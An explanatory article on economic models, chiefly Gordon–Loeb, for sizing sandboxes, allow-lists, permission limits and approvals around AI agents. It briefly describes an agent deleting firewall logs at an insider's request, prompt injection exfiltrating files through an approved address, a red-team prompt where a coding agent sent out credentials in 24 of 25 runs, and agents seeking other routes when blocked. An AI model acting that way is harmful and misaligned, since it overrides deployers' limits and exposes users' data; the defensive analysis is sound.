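# How much containment an AI agent deployment warrants: economic models

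## What it means to contain an AI agent, and who bears the costs

Economic models of AI containment describe how tightly a firm should restrict an AI agent it uses. Tighter restriction makes harmful incidents rarer or smaller, but it costs money and prevents the agent from doing some useful work. The models express these benefits and losses in one unit, usually dollars a year, to find the level of restriction with the lowest total cost. They grew out of the economics of information security, a field that took shape around 2000. In 2000, the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that security depends on incentives as much as on technique, and that the party at risk should be the one that can pay to reduce the risk. AI agent deployments often don't meet that condition, because an incident can hurt others besides the firm that sets the agent's limits.

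Official guidance tends to indicate whether to be more or less cautious, but not how much containment is enough. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put risk containment ahead of efficiency. In contrast, *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that because agents can now do work that once took a person or a team, the cost of leaving them idle strongly favours adoption, as long as someone can cap the damage. Neither document specifies how much a firm should spend on containment.

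### Agents and deployments

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can adaptively perform complex tasks, use tools and interact with its environment in pursuit of goals, with little or no human oversight. An agent built on a language model might run commands, edit files or send requests to other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that there is no consensus definition. It draws a distinction that matters for the economics, between an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) and its autonomy (how far it decides for itself when and how to act).

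Deployment means putting an AI agent into operational use for particular users and with particular permissions. The same model can therefore be used in deployments with very different stakes. An agent that can only read a database can do far less harm than the same agent when it can also change the database.

A hypothetical firm runs an agent that installs updates and repairs faults in software its customers also rely on. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case, in which an update agent has broad write access across a company's file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both, although it only needed permission to install patches.

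### Four ways to limit an agent

Containment means limiting what an agent can reach or do. Isolation strength is how little the agent can reach outside its assigned environment. Firms can use four main measures, and most combine several.

A sandbox can be a separate computer or a walled-off space on a shared one (a container), and running an agent's commands there limits which files and programs a bad command can damage. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), this works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. It does not protect against a tool that runs outside it. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, use the word differently, for a controlled setting that produces evidence about a system before release. An agent can pass its tests in that kind of sandbox and then be deployed with no isolation.

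A network allow-list names the addresses an agent may contact and blocks the rest, which limits where data can go and where hostile material can come from. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks by its coding agent Codex have no internet access by default because of the risks of stolen code or secrets, malware, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file redirect the agent. But a maintenance agent cannot fetch an update from a blocked server, which is why *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agents' code, calls network access essential but dangerous. An allow-list can also be too coarse. In a case Anthropic describes, its Cowork product had to allow traffic to the company's own servers. A malicious file supplied an attacker's account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account at the approved address.

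File and credential limits determine what the agent may read, change or delete, and which systems it can log in to. Cowork, for example, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion, and it keeps the user's passwords and keys outside the virtual machine. These limits and the network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a compromised agent could send out any sensitive files it can read if its network access is open, and could escape the sandbox and gain network access if its file access is open.

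Human approval makes the agent stop before certain actions until a person agrees. IMDA suggests it for irreversible steps such as permanent deletion and payments. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests, and that they looked less closely as the requests piled up. For that reason, the company classes approval as supervision and reserves "containment" for hard boundaries on access. In an economic model the two belong together, since a required approval also withholds actions from the agent and takes somebody's time. But the hundredth approval request of the day probably adds much less safety than the first.

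Containment can vary even within one company. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic sandboxes only some of its internal agents.

### What training and monitoring do instead

Containment limits what an AI agent is able to do, whereas training it to behave well changes what it tends to do. In an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that looked like routine work but included a set-up step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 runs. Training offered little protection because the request came from the legitimate user. Blocking the address or making the credentials file unreadable to the agent would have stopped the theft regardless of anyone's intent.

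That result came from one prompt, so 24 in 25 is not a reliable estimate for attacks in general. On a public test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases when they had a hundred attempts and could adapt. Training can therefore make an incident much less likely, but a persistent attacker may still succeed.

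Detection works after an incident has begun. OpenAI (2026) treats control and visibility as the two halves of running Codex in-house. Its logs record prompts, approvals, tool results and blocked connections, and security staff use them to tell a harmless mistake from something worse. Good detection can cut an incident short, but it cannot retrieve data that has already left. Sometimes it finds nothing odd, because the log of a theft by a hijacked agent may show only a successful, authorised request. Isolation can also hinder detection. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security-monitoring software could not see inside the virtual machine that contained the agent.

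A model of containment spending usually takes the quality of training and monitoring as given, and asks what further limits would add.

### Who decides and who pays

The developer makes the model. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its permissions, and the user gives it tasks. A third party is anyone harmed who is neither the developer nor the deployer, so a customer who loses data counts as one even if they were using the agent. One company can hold two of these roles, as Anthropic does when its own staff use Claude.

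The containment decision belongs mostly to the deployer, who controls in practice what an agent can do. Developers can ship safe defaults, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that they cannot alone enforce least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

Deployers do not bear all the consequences of an incident. The deployer's own loss is what the incident costs it before any liability payment: repairs, downtime and lost business. The outside loss falls on others, and economists call it an externality when the deployer does not pay for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that orders supplies. A wrong order affects the vendor, a rival seller, the buyer's cash and perhaps workers' safety, though none of these people took part in the decision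 to let the agent order. The agent places forty such orders before anyone looks, and the book treats this capacity for repetition as the difference between an agent's error and a clerk's. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act on people's online accounts, counts privacy leaks, fraud, system load and security weaknesses among the costs to platforms and third parties. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers also bear only some of the potential cost of the risks their systems create.

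These losses have to be weighed against the costs of containment. Someone has to build it, and the custom-built parts may need the most care. In Anthropic's experience, the standard isolation software held up, but the allow-list filter that its own engineers wrote failed.

Once containment is set up, the firm also bears the cost of running it. According to *Sandlock*, an agent may launch short commands dozens of times a minute, and a typical container adds some hundreds of milliseconds to each launch. At 0.3 seconds each, thirty launches a minute would add nine seconds of delay. Staff time spent on approvals is also a running cost, but a sandbox can save some of that time. When Anthropic put its coding agent in a sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%.

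The third item is the capability cost, the value of work that the agent can no longer do or does more slowly. Anthropic's most tightly enclosed product runs code in a temporary container with no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. These restrictions mean it can do very little damage, but they also limit it to a very narrow range of jobs.

Last come the incidents that still happen. IMDA calls this residual risk and tells organisations to judge whether it is tolerable, without saying how.

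The deployer pays to build and run containment, and it bears nearly all of the loss in the agent's capability. It shares the losses from incidents that still occur with everyone else.

### Expected loss and the marginal rule

Expected loss is the probability of an incident multiplied by its cost. Suppose that without added containment the maintenance agent has a 0.2 chance each year of causing a serious incident, and that such an incident would cost the firm $2 million and others $6 million. These figures are invented, chosen to keep the sums easy. The firm's expected own loss is then

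0.2 × $2 million = $400,000 a year.

The same sum for outsiders gives $1.2 million, so the expected loss to everyone is $1.6 million a year.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a model of how firms deploy AI under cyber risk, uses expected loss in the same way and describes it as standard practice in security economics. It also calls the figure a lower bound for organisations with ordinary attitudes to risk. Most firms would pay somewhat more than the expected loss of $400,000 to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $2 million. Containment can reduce either the probability of an incident or its cost, and halving either would cut the maintenance firm's expected loss by $200,000. An approval step mainly makes the incident less likely, while a separate machine mainly limits the damage.

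How far should the firm go? The marginal rule is to add containment until the next dollar spent saves only a dollar of expected loss. "Spent" has to cover all the costs of the measure, lost capability included. Say that a first measure costs $60,000 a year on that reckoning and cuts the chance of an incident from 0.20 to 0.15. It saves the firm

0.05 × $2 million = $100,000,

and is worth buying. If a second measure at the same price cuts the chance only from 0.15 to 0.13, it saves the firm $40,000, and the firm should stop before it.

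The rule relies on diminishing returns, which modellers generally assume: each further step achieves less than the one before. *Delegation Rights* sets the harm to others at ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where ρ₀ is the baseline risk, i is the investment made on the agent's side and ρ₁ is how well that investment works. If ρ₁ is 1, the first unit of investment halves the harm, and the second reduces it only to a third of the baseline. Real measures do not always follow this pattern. If file limits achieve little without network limits, and the reverse, a firm that assesses them one at a time may reject both even though the pair would have been worth its cost, so it is sensible to assess such measures together.

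The second measure, which the firm turned down, would also have saved other people 0.02 × $6 million, or $120,000 a year. Counting everyone, it would have saved $160,000 and cost $60,000. The economic models compare the level of containment the firm would choose with the level that would be best for everyone, and explain why the two differ.

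## How much an expected loss can justify spending: the Gordon–Loeb model

The marginal rule lets a firm judge one containment measure at a time, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the whole budget. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb derived such a limit for information security by replacing the list of measures with a smooth curve that relates spending to the probability of a breach. For the curves they studied, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on prevention. At least one recent book applies this limit to AI agents, but the limit depends on the shape of the curve and doesn't hold for some kinds of containment.

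### The model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, model a firm protecting one set of information. A threat occurs with probability t. If the firm adds no protection, the threat succeeds with probability v, called the vulnerability, and costs the firm λ. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm cannot change t, so they combine it with the loss as L = tλ. The expected loss without added protection is vL.

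For the firm with the maintenance agent, we can set t to 1, assuming that an agent running all year will eventually receive a malicious or confusing request. L is then the firm's own loss of $2 million. With v at 0.2, the expected loss vL is $400,000 a year.

The firm now spends z dollars, which lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb call S the security breach probability function. For agents, "incident probability function" is the more natural name. They place three conditions on it:

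- S(z, 0) = 0, so an asset that nobody can breach stays safe at any level of spending.
- S(0, v) = v, so the risk stays where it was if the firm spends nothing.
- Each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before, and S approaches zero without ever reaching it.

They also require S to be smooth (twice differentiable, with a continuous second derivative), so that calculus applies. The firm picks z to maximise its net benefit,

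(v − S(z, v)) × L − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. At the best level of spending, z\*,

−S′(z\*, v) × L = 1,

where S′ is the change in probability per extra dollar. This first-order condition is the marginal rule in symbols.

As before, spending on an agent's containment has to include lost capability. Gordon and Loeb remark that a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground is invulnerable but also inaccessible, though they leave this conflict between security and access out of their model.

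### Where the 37% comes from

A firm that spends its whole expected loss on prevention cannot come out ahead, so z\* must be below vL. Anything tighter requires knowing more about S. Gordon and Loeb examine two families of functions:

- the power family, S = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1;
- the exponential family, S = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0.

In both, α measures how much protection a dollar buys. A higher β makes the power curve fall faster.

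The limit for the power family takes a few lines to derive. Its first-order condition is

αβvL / (αz\* + 1)^(β+1) = 1.

Write u for αz\* + 1. Then z\* = (u − 1)/α and αvL = u^(β+1)/β, and dividing one by the other gives the share of the expected loss that the firm should spend:

z\*/(vL) = β(u − 1) / u^(β+1).

This share is largest when u = (β + 1)/β, where it equals (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). That is 25% for β = 1, about 30% for β = 2, and about 35% for β = 10. As β grows, the maximum approaches but never reaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, where e (about 2.718) is the base of natural logarithms. In the exponential family, the share is ln(x)/x, where x = −αvL ln v. This share peaks at exactly 1/e when x = e.

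So 37% is a ceiling, and the right amount is often far below it. Suppose the maintenance firm's function is

S = 0.2 / (0.00001z + 1).

Here β = 1 and αvL = 0.00001 × $400,000 = 4, so the optimum is (√4 − 1)/0.00001 = $100,000. The ceiling is $400,000/e, or about $147,000.

| Containment spending | Chance of an incident | Expected own loss | Total cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.200 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
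| $50,000 | 0.133 | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.100 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $147,000 | 0.081 | $162,000 | $309,000 |
| $200,000 | 0.067 | $133,000 | $333,000 |
| $300,000 | 0.050 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

At the optimum the firm still faces a one-in-ten chance of an incident every year. Halving that chance again would take so much spending that the firm would be no better off than with no containment. A firm that treated the ceiling as its budget would waste only about $9,000 a year, but the waste could be much larger with another value of α. If containment worked a quarter as well per dollar (α = 0.0000025), the best budget would be zero. If it worked ten times as well, the best budget would be about $53,000, because a small amount would buy most of the protection. The expected loss is $400,000 in all three cases, so a firm cannot set its budget from the expected loss alone.

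### Why the riskiest asset may not get the most money

The most likely incidents don't always justify the most spending. For a given L, z\* rises with v in the power family, but in the exponential family it rises and then falls. When v is close to 1, raising it to a higher power barely changes it, so spending barely reduces the probability of an incident. Gordon and Loeb calculate that with α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, protection is worth buying only for vulnerabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Their example is a planned sale of a business unit, where so many people know about the sale that watching a few of them would hardly help. An agent with standing access to hundreds of systems through dozens of shared accounts might be similar, because closing one route leaves plenty of others.

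The most vulnerable asset can also get less money because a small amount of protection removes most of its expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which restates the model for managers, gives the example of a fictional appliance manufacturer that allocates money in steps of $1 million. One of its databases has an 80% chance of a breach that would cost $100 million. The first million cuts the expected loss from $80 million to $10 million, and a fourth million is not worth spending, so the database gets $3 million. Another database of the same value has a 60% chance of a breach, but its expected loss falls more slowly with spending, so it gets $4 million. In both examples, spending depends on how much the next dollar would reduce the expected loss. A ranking of agent deployments by risk, which many firms will have, therefore does not show which deployments should get the most containment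 money.

### Curves that break the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether 1/e applied to every function meeting their conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. His function is

S = v(1 − z/b)^k for z below b, and zero from there on.

The new quantity b is the price of removing the threat completely. He solved the first-order condition and found that the optimal share of the expected loss can be as high as ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1). This is close to 1/e when k is very large and rises as k falls, reaching one half at k = 2. For the maintenance firm, with k = 2 and b = $400,000, the best budget is $200,000. The firm's total cost is then $300,000, the same as in the table, but it spends twice as much on containment and has half as many incidents.

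This function reaches zero, which Gordon and Loeb's conditions forbid. Willemson notes that the optimum lies at z = b/k, well before the curve touches zero, so he can keep the curve up to some point past the optimum and attach a tail that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, without changing the answer. He also showed that the share approaches 100% as k falls towards 1, if the second derivative need not be continuous. Dropping that requirement seems unnecessary, since a smooth tail can be attached in the same way for any k above 1.

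*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) later proved that the ceiling holds under an added condition. If S is log-convex in z (its logarithm is convex), a firm indifferent to risk never spends more than 1/e of its expected loss. Under ordinary diminishing returns, each dollar removes a smaller *amount* of risk than the one before. Log-convexity also requires that each dollar remove no larger a *proportion* of the risk that is left. Suppose two equal steps of spending cut the chance of an incident from 0.20 to 0.10 and then to 0.06. They remove 50% and then 40% of the remaining risk, which fits log-convexity. If the second step instead cuts the chance from 0.10 to 0.02, the amounts removed still diminish (0.10, then 0.08), but the proportions rise from 50% to 80%, and the ceiling may fail.

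Lelarge's proof is short enough to follow in words. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. The last dollar there saves one dollar, which is a proportion 1/R of what remains. Under log-convexity every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Working back from z\* to zero, the original expected loss must therefore be at least R × e^(z\*/R). It follows that

z\*/(vL) ≤ (z\*/R) × e^(−z\*/R),

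and no number r makes r × e^(−r) larger than 1/e. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, also extended the rule to a wide class of functions. Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, describe log-convexity as necessary for the 37% result, which is too strong. It guarantees the ceiling, but a firm can stay under 37% without it. If the maintenance firm could remove its whole risk for $40,000 on a Willemson curve with k = 2, it would spend $38,000, or less than 10% of its expected loss.

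### Removing a permission

Lelarge gives one reason to expect log-convexity. If each protection independently lets through a fixed fraction of attacks, the fractions multiply, and a firm that buys the best-value protections first will remove a smaller proportion of the remaining risk with each additional dollar. A stack of filters protecting an AI agent against prompt injection might follow this pattern, as long as an attack that gets past one filter is no more likely than other attacks to get past the next.

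Removing a permission, by contrast, can eliminate a kind of incident at a finite cost, as in Willemson's function. Suppose incidents like the update agent's deletion of firewall logs, which its account allowed, make up 0.05 of the firm's 0.20 annual probability and so account for $100,000 of the expected loss. An account that can install patches but can't touch the logs would prevent these incidents for $80,000 a year, including engineers' time and the clean-up jobs that staff would have to do by hand. The firm should make the change, since it saves $100,000 for $80,000. But a firm that applied the 37% limit to this risk would spend at most about $37,000 and leave the permission in place, because the change can't be made in part.

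The $80,000 is only 20% of the whole $400,000, so nobody would notice a violation of the limit. But if the firm faced four such risks, each removable for $80,000, it would be right to spend $320,000, or 80% of its expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb anticipated part of this. Their result requires that there be no new fixed costs, and they note that a fixed cost F raises the optimal share by F/(vL) in both of their families of curves. They defend smooth curves on the grounds that firms can often break security spending into small increments, such as a few more hours of somebody's time. This describes monitoring fairly well but permissions poorly. File and network limits that work only as a pair violate a more basic assumption, diminishing returns, because the second limit removes more risk than the first. Krutilla and colleagues cite work by Kjell Hausken on curves that violate this assumption,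 such as S-shaped ones, for which the best budget can jump and exceed 37% of the expected loss.

Attackers can still do harm through the access that remains, as when one used an approved address to take files out of Anthropic's Cowork. So the risk is zero only for the route that the firm closed. But Willemson's substitute tail shows that the ceiling can still fail when the remaining risk is very small rather than zero.

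*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the rule to agents without any of these qualifications. It advises spending no more than a third of expected harm on human review, circuit breakers and record-keeping combined, and calls a programme that spends more "over-insuring". That may be sound for review and record-keeping, but as a limit on containment in general it could lead a firm to keep permissions it ought to remove.

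### Risk aversion, time and the size of the loss

The ceiling also assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about the average outcome. Gordon and Loeb think this is reasonable for most security problems, but they explicitly exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A firm that dislikes risk will spend more. If a $2 million loss would force the maintenance firm to borrow on bad terms or lay off staff, and so hurt it as much as a $4 million loss would hurt a risk-neutral firm, its optimal spending rises from $100,000 to about $183,000. That is 46% of the expected loss, compared with a risk-neutral maximum of 25% for the same curve. The limit is probably least useful to small firms running agents with access to everything they own.

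The model covers a single period, so it treats protection as something the firm uses up and buys again each year. Krutilla and colleagues extend it to a firm that builds up a stock of protection, which wears out at a rate δ a year and ties up money that could earn a return r. For the power family, their solution replaces αβvL in the formula for the optimum with αβvL/(r + δ). The one-period model is the special case in which r + δ equals 1. If the maintenance firm's containment loses a quarter of its value each year and money costs 5%, r + δ is 0.3. The firm should then build containment worth about $265,000, spend $66,000 a year keeping it up, and accept an incident probability of 0.055 instead of 0.1. It ends up better protected for a smaller annual outlay. How far this helps with agents depends on δ. An isolated machine may last for years, while a list of permitted tools may need rewriting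 whenever the agent gets new ones.

L is also a fixed number in the model, but an agent can multiply the loss by repeating an error, as with the forty purchase orders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a cost function for this. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the harm expected from an isolated unreviewed action, and g the strength with which errors feed further errors. The cost per action is

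c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ga).

If errors don't spread (g = 0) and h is below c, the firm should review nothing. But with g = 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when h is 0.3 of the review cost, and only 8% when h is 0.8 of it. These parameters are illustrative, and according to the book, nobody has estimated them.

A limit on repetition, such as a cap on orders per day, makes an incident smaller but not less likely. In Gordon and Loeb's model, spending affects only the probability of an incident. Lelarge's proof uses only the product of probability and loss, so the ceiling still holds if spending also shrinks the loss, provided that the expected loss as a whole is log-convex. A loss that depends on how widely the firm deploys the agent is harder to accommodate, and *The Security Cost of Intelligence* builds that dependence into its own model. Gordon and Loeb's L also includes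 only the firm's own loss, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that adds losses outside the firm. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) replaces the single threat with attacks that arrive in bursts.

### Attackers who adapt, and agents that make mistakes

Gordon and Loeb assume that a threat arrives with probability t whatever the firm does, though they acknowledge that real attackers change their strategies when defences improve. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender can pay to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, or to repair the damage faster afterwards. The attacker sees both choices and decides how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender does best to fund both,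 one or neither. The model also identifies the cheapest combination that makes searching unprofitable for the attacker.

That last result matters for the ceiling because, if enough spending persuades attackers to give up, the probability of an attack falls to zero at a finite level of spending, as in Willemson's function. Attackers who adapt can also make protection worth less than it looks, because one who finds a deployment well defended may turn to another that the same firm left undefended.

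Majumdar and Chavan also give some reason to doubt that enough money always brings the risk close to zero. They suppose that a system is open to N possible attacks, that each round of testing finds any given unrepaired one with a probability of at least ε, and that repairs work and last. The chance that any attack remains after n rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^n. With 1,000 possible attacks and ε = 0.05, 225 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that all of them have been repaired. But if the set of attacks keeps growing, as it does when agents handle longer inputs, each attack is eventually repaired but some other attack is always open, and a persistent attacker needs only one. Containment has an advantage because it can limit the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of.

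The model arguably fits an agent's own errors better than it fits attacks. Gordon and Loeb suggest that it could guide the protection of assets other than information. For errors, t becomes the probability that the agent attempts something harmful, and v the probability that nothing stops the attempt. Errors don't adapt to the firm's defences as an attacker might, so the model's assumption of a passive threat is a reasonable approximation. The assumption that the firm can't influence t is less reasonable, because the firm can lower t by giving the agent fewer or simpler tasks.

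An agent can also play an active part in some errors. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of agents doing economic tasks such as trading and setting wages, points out that pressure to perform can lead to unsafe behaviour without anyone asking the agent to break a rule. An agent trying hard to finish a job may look for another route when it finds one blocked. Closing a single route then removes less risk than a firm would estimate from past incidents, so the firm should judge the routes together.

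### What is known about S

The analysis so far has taken S as given, but no firm knows its own S. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for estimating either the probabilities or the loss. Colorado State University's lecture slides, *Gordon-Loeb Models*, note that they derived the model without using any data. However, *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007), from Gordon and Loeb's own institution, the Robert H. Smith School of Business, reports that researchers had tested the model and "at least partially confirmed" it in several settings.

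The best-known test is a 2005 study of Japanese firms by Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura, which used data on computer viruses spread by email and found that the exponential family fitted better than the power family. Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, calls this evidence "rather remote". The study compared only those two families, so another might fit better. It also used the ratio of S at two levels of spending, and many different functions produce the same ratio. Willemson adds that the exponential family can't be quite right, because at v = 1 it implies that no amount of spending reduces the chance of a breach. Krutilla and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Scott Farrow and Jules Szanton, which concluded that the form of S is an empirical question and that several plausible candidates would put the optimum above 37%.

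There appears to be no published estimate of S for AI agents. The closest substitutes are tests of individual isolation systems, several of which *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews. One design, which makes agent actions reversible, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in its developers' own evaluation. Another, IsolateGPT, keeps third-party components apart and added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. Each of these figures describes one measure at one setting, but estimating the curve requires the rate of incidents in real use at several levels of spending, in dollars. Block rates for single controls also don't capture measures that work mainly by improving other measures, which is why *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) abandons the Gordon–Loeb approach.

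Even decent data might not determine the best budget. Suppose the maintenance firm knew two points on its curve exactly, a 0.2 chance of an incident with no containment and a 0.1 chance with $100,000 of it. A power curve with β = 1, an exponential curve and a Willemson curve with k = 2 all pass through both points, but the best budgets under them are $100,000, $147,000 and $196,000 respectively. The firm could tell the curves apart by spending $200,000 and recording incidents, because the annual probabilities at that level would be 0.067, 0.050 and 0.034. But distinguishing 5% a year from 3.4% would take several hundred years of experience with one deployment, or pooled records from several hundred similar ones.

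## What stronger isolation costs in lost capability

An AI agent with less access can usually do less. The figure for containment spending has so far covered both the money a firm pays out and the work its agent can no longer do. Separating the two shows that lost capability can cut the best containment budget by more than half, or to zero.

### Adding lost output to the model

Let z now stand for money alone, and suppose that each dollar of it also loses the firm k dollars of output. The firm then minimises

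S(z, v) × L + z + kz,

and the first-order condition becomes

−S_z × L = 1 + k,

where S_z is the change in the incident probability per extra dollar, written S′ before. The last dollar now has to save 1 + k dollars of expected loss instead of one. For the maintenance firm, with S = 0.2 / (0.00001z + 1) and an own loss of $2 million, the solution is

z\* = (2/√(1 + k) − 1) / 0.00001.

| Output lost per dollar spent (k) | Best spending | Lost output | Chance of an incident | Total cost to the firm |
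|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $0 | 0.100 | $300,000 |
| 0.5 | $63,000 | $32,000 | 0.122 | $340,000 |
| 1 | $41,000 | $41,000 | 0.141 | $366,000 |
| 3 | $0 | $0 | 0.200 | $400,000 |

At k = 3 the firm should buy no containment, because even the first dollar spent costs $4 and saves only $4 of expected loss. If k is 1 and the firm spends $100,000 because it overlooked lost output, it also loses $100,000 of output and still expects $200,000 of incident losses. The total is $400,000, the same as with no containment.

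The 1/e ceiling now covers spending and lost output together. If y is their sum, (1 + k)z, the firm's curve becomes 0.2 / (αy/(1 + k) + 1), which is the same power curve with a smaller α. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling holds for every α, so y can't exceed vL/e, or about $147,000. The limit on spending alone is vL/e divided by 1 + k, or about $74,000 when k is 1. The same argument works for any log-convex curve, since stretching the horizontal axis leaves it log-convex.

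In practice, k will rarely be constant. The ceiling still holds if each further dollar spent reduces output by at least as much as the one before. It may fail if most of the reduction comes at the start, as when a firm first cuts off an agent's network access and then spends more on refinements.

k can also be negative. Where a hard boundary lets an agent run without step-by-step approval, isolation saves staff time, as it did when Anthropic's sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. If each dollar of isolation freed 50 cents' worth of time, the maintenance firm should spend about $183,000. That is 46% of its expected loss, well above 37%, though the net cost after the saved time is only about $91,000.

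### Why the choices come in steps

Isolation mostly comes in discrete steps, so a smooth curve describes it less well than it describes protection a firm can buy by the hour. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, an early paper on testing human-level AI safely, sorted containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as burdensome as using a software library. Medium containment noticeably compromises performance or ease of development, and heavy containment severely hinders the system's performance, development or usefulness. One heavy measure limits a system's output to a few multiple-choice questions, which stops it from persuading people to release it but makes it far less useful. They expected researchers at the time to adopt only light measures.

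Current products leave similar gaps. A sandbox can share the host computer's kernel (the core of its operating system) or give the agent its own kernel in a small virtual machine called a microVM, with no option in between. Much of the difficulty also comes with the first step, which is using a sandbox at all. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed users of coding agents, 33 of whom were current or former sandbox users. Eight reported difficulty getting network connections to work, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found sharing files hard or slow. The survey was informal and its respondents were highly technical, so other users may well find the first step harder.

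Suppose the maintenance firm has three options. Tier A adds no containment, Tier B is a container with a network allow-list, and Tier C is a separate machine with no network connection. The figures are again invented, and the costs in the table include lost output.

| Tier | Yearly cost | Chance of an incident | Expected own loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no added containment | $0 | 0.20 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
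| B: container with allow-list | $150,000 | 0.08 | $160,000 | $310,000 |
| C: separate machine, no network | $600,000 | 0.01 | $20,000 | $620,000 |

The firm picks B. C nearly eliminates incidents, but a maintenance agent without a network can't fetch updates, so staff would have to carry them over by hand or do the work themselves.

The choice depends on the size of the loss. Two tiers cost the same in total when the extra cost of the stronger one equals the expected loss it avoids, so the switching loss is the extra cost divided by the drop in probability. From A to B it is

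$150,000 / (0.20 − 0.08) = $1.25 million,

and from B to C it is

($600,000 − $150,000) / (0.08 − 0.01) ≈ $6.43 million.

A firm that would lose less than $1.25 million in an incident should stay with A, and one that would lose more than $6.43 million should choose C. Anywhere between those figures, B is the right choice. A firm that estimates its loss at $2 million should therefore still choose B if the true loss is $6 million. Firms know little about their losses, so it is a practical advantage that isolation comes in steps. However, adding the loss to others can push the total past a switching point that the firm's own loss doesn't reach.

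Firms' choices also depend on which products are available. If nobody sold B, firms would move from A to C once their loss from an incident exceeded $600,000 / 0.19, or about $3.16 million. Introducing B makes firms with losses between $1.25 million and $3.16 million safer. But firms with losses between $3.16 million and $6.43 million would choose B instead of C, raising their chance of an incident from 0.01 to 0.08. This switch is rational for them because it saves them money.

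For the maintenance firm, B is better than A as long as B costs less than $240,000 a year. C would be better than B only if C cost less than $290,000 a year. The firm therefore needs to know how isolation affects its agent's output at least as well as it knows the incident probabilities.

### What one developer chose for its own products

Anthropic isolates three products in three different ways, mainly because their users need different things. Code run in the claude.ai chat service gets a temporary container on the company's servers, which limits it to the narrow range of jobs described earlier.

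Claude Code, a coding agent, runs on the user's own machine and would be of limited use without access to that machine's files, command line and network. Anthropic first relied on human approval, reasoning that developers can read the commands they approve. When users began to tire of the approval requests, Anthropic added a sandbox that shares the machine's kernel and starts quickly. The sandboxed agent can read files and write within its workspace, but it has no network access by default.

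Cowork is meant for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to be able to judge a command-line instruction. It therefore ran the agent in a full virtual machine, whose boundary does not depend on the user's judgement. Users had to wait for the machine to start, and if it failed to start they could not use the product. Anthropic later moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out locally installed tool connectors, some of which needed to reach databases and other programs on the user's computer. Both changes gave up some isolation for reliability, although Anthropic judged the security impact of the first to be minimal.

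These choices in effect assign different tiers to different jobs, and none came with a published estimate of k. Independent tests have begun to provide part of that estimate.

### How much work restricted agents still finish

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurement so far, running twelve coding agents on the 89 command-line tasks of a public benchmark, three times each, under three policies. The open policy gave agents administrator rights, an unrestricted network and a writable file system. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy, based on common company restrictions, also limited the network to 205 approved domains and made files outside a small working area read-only.

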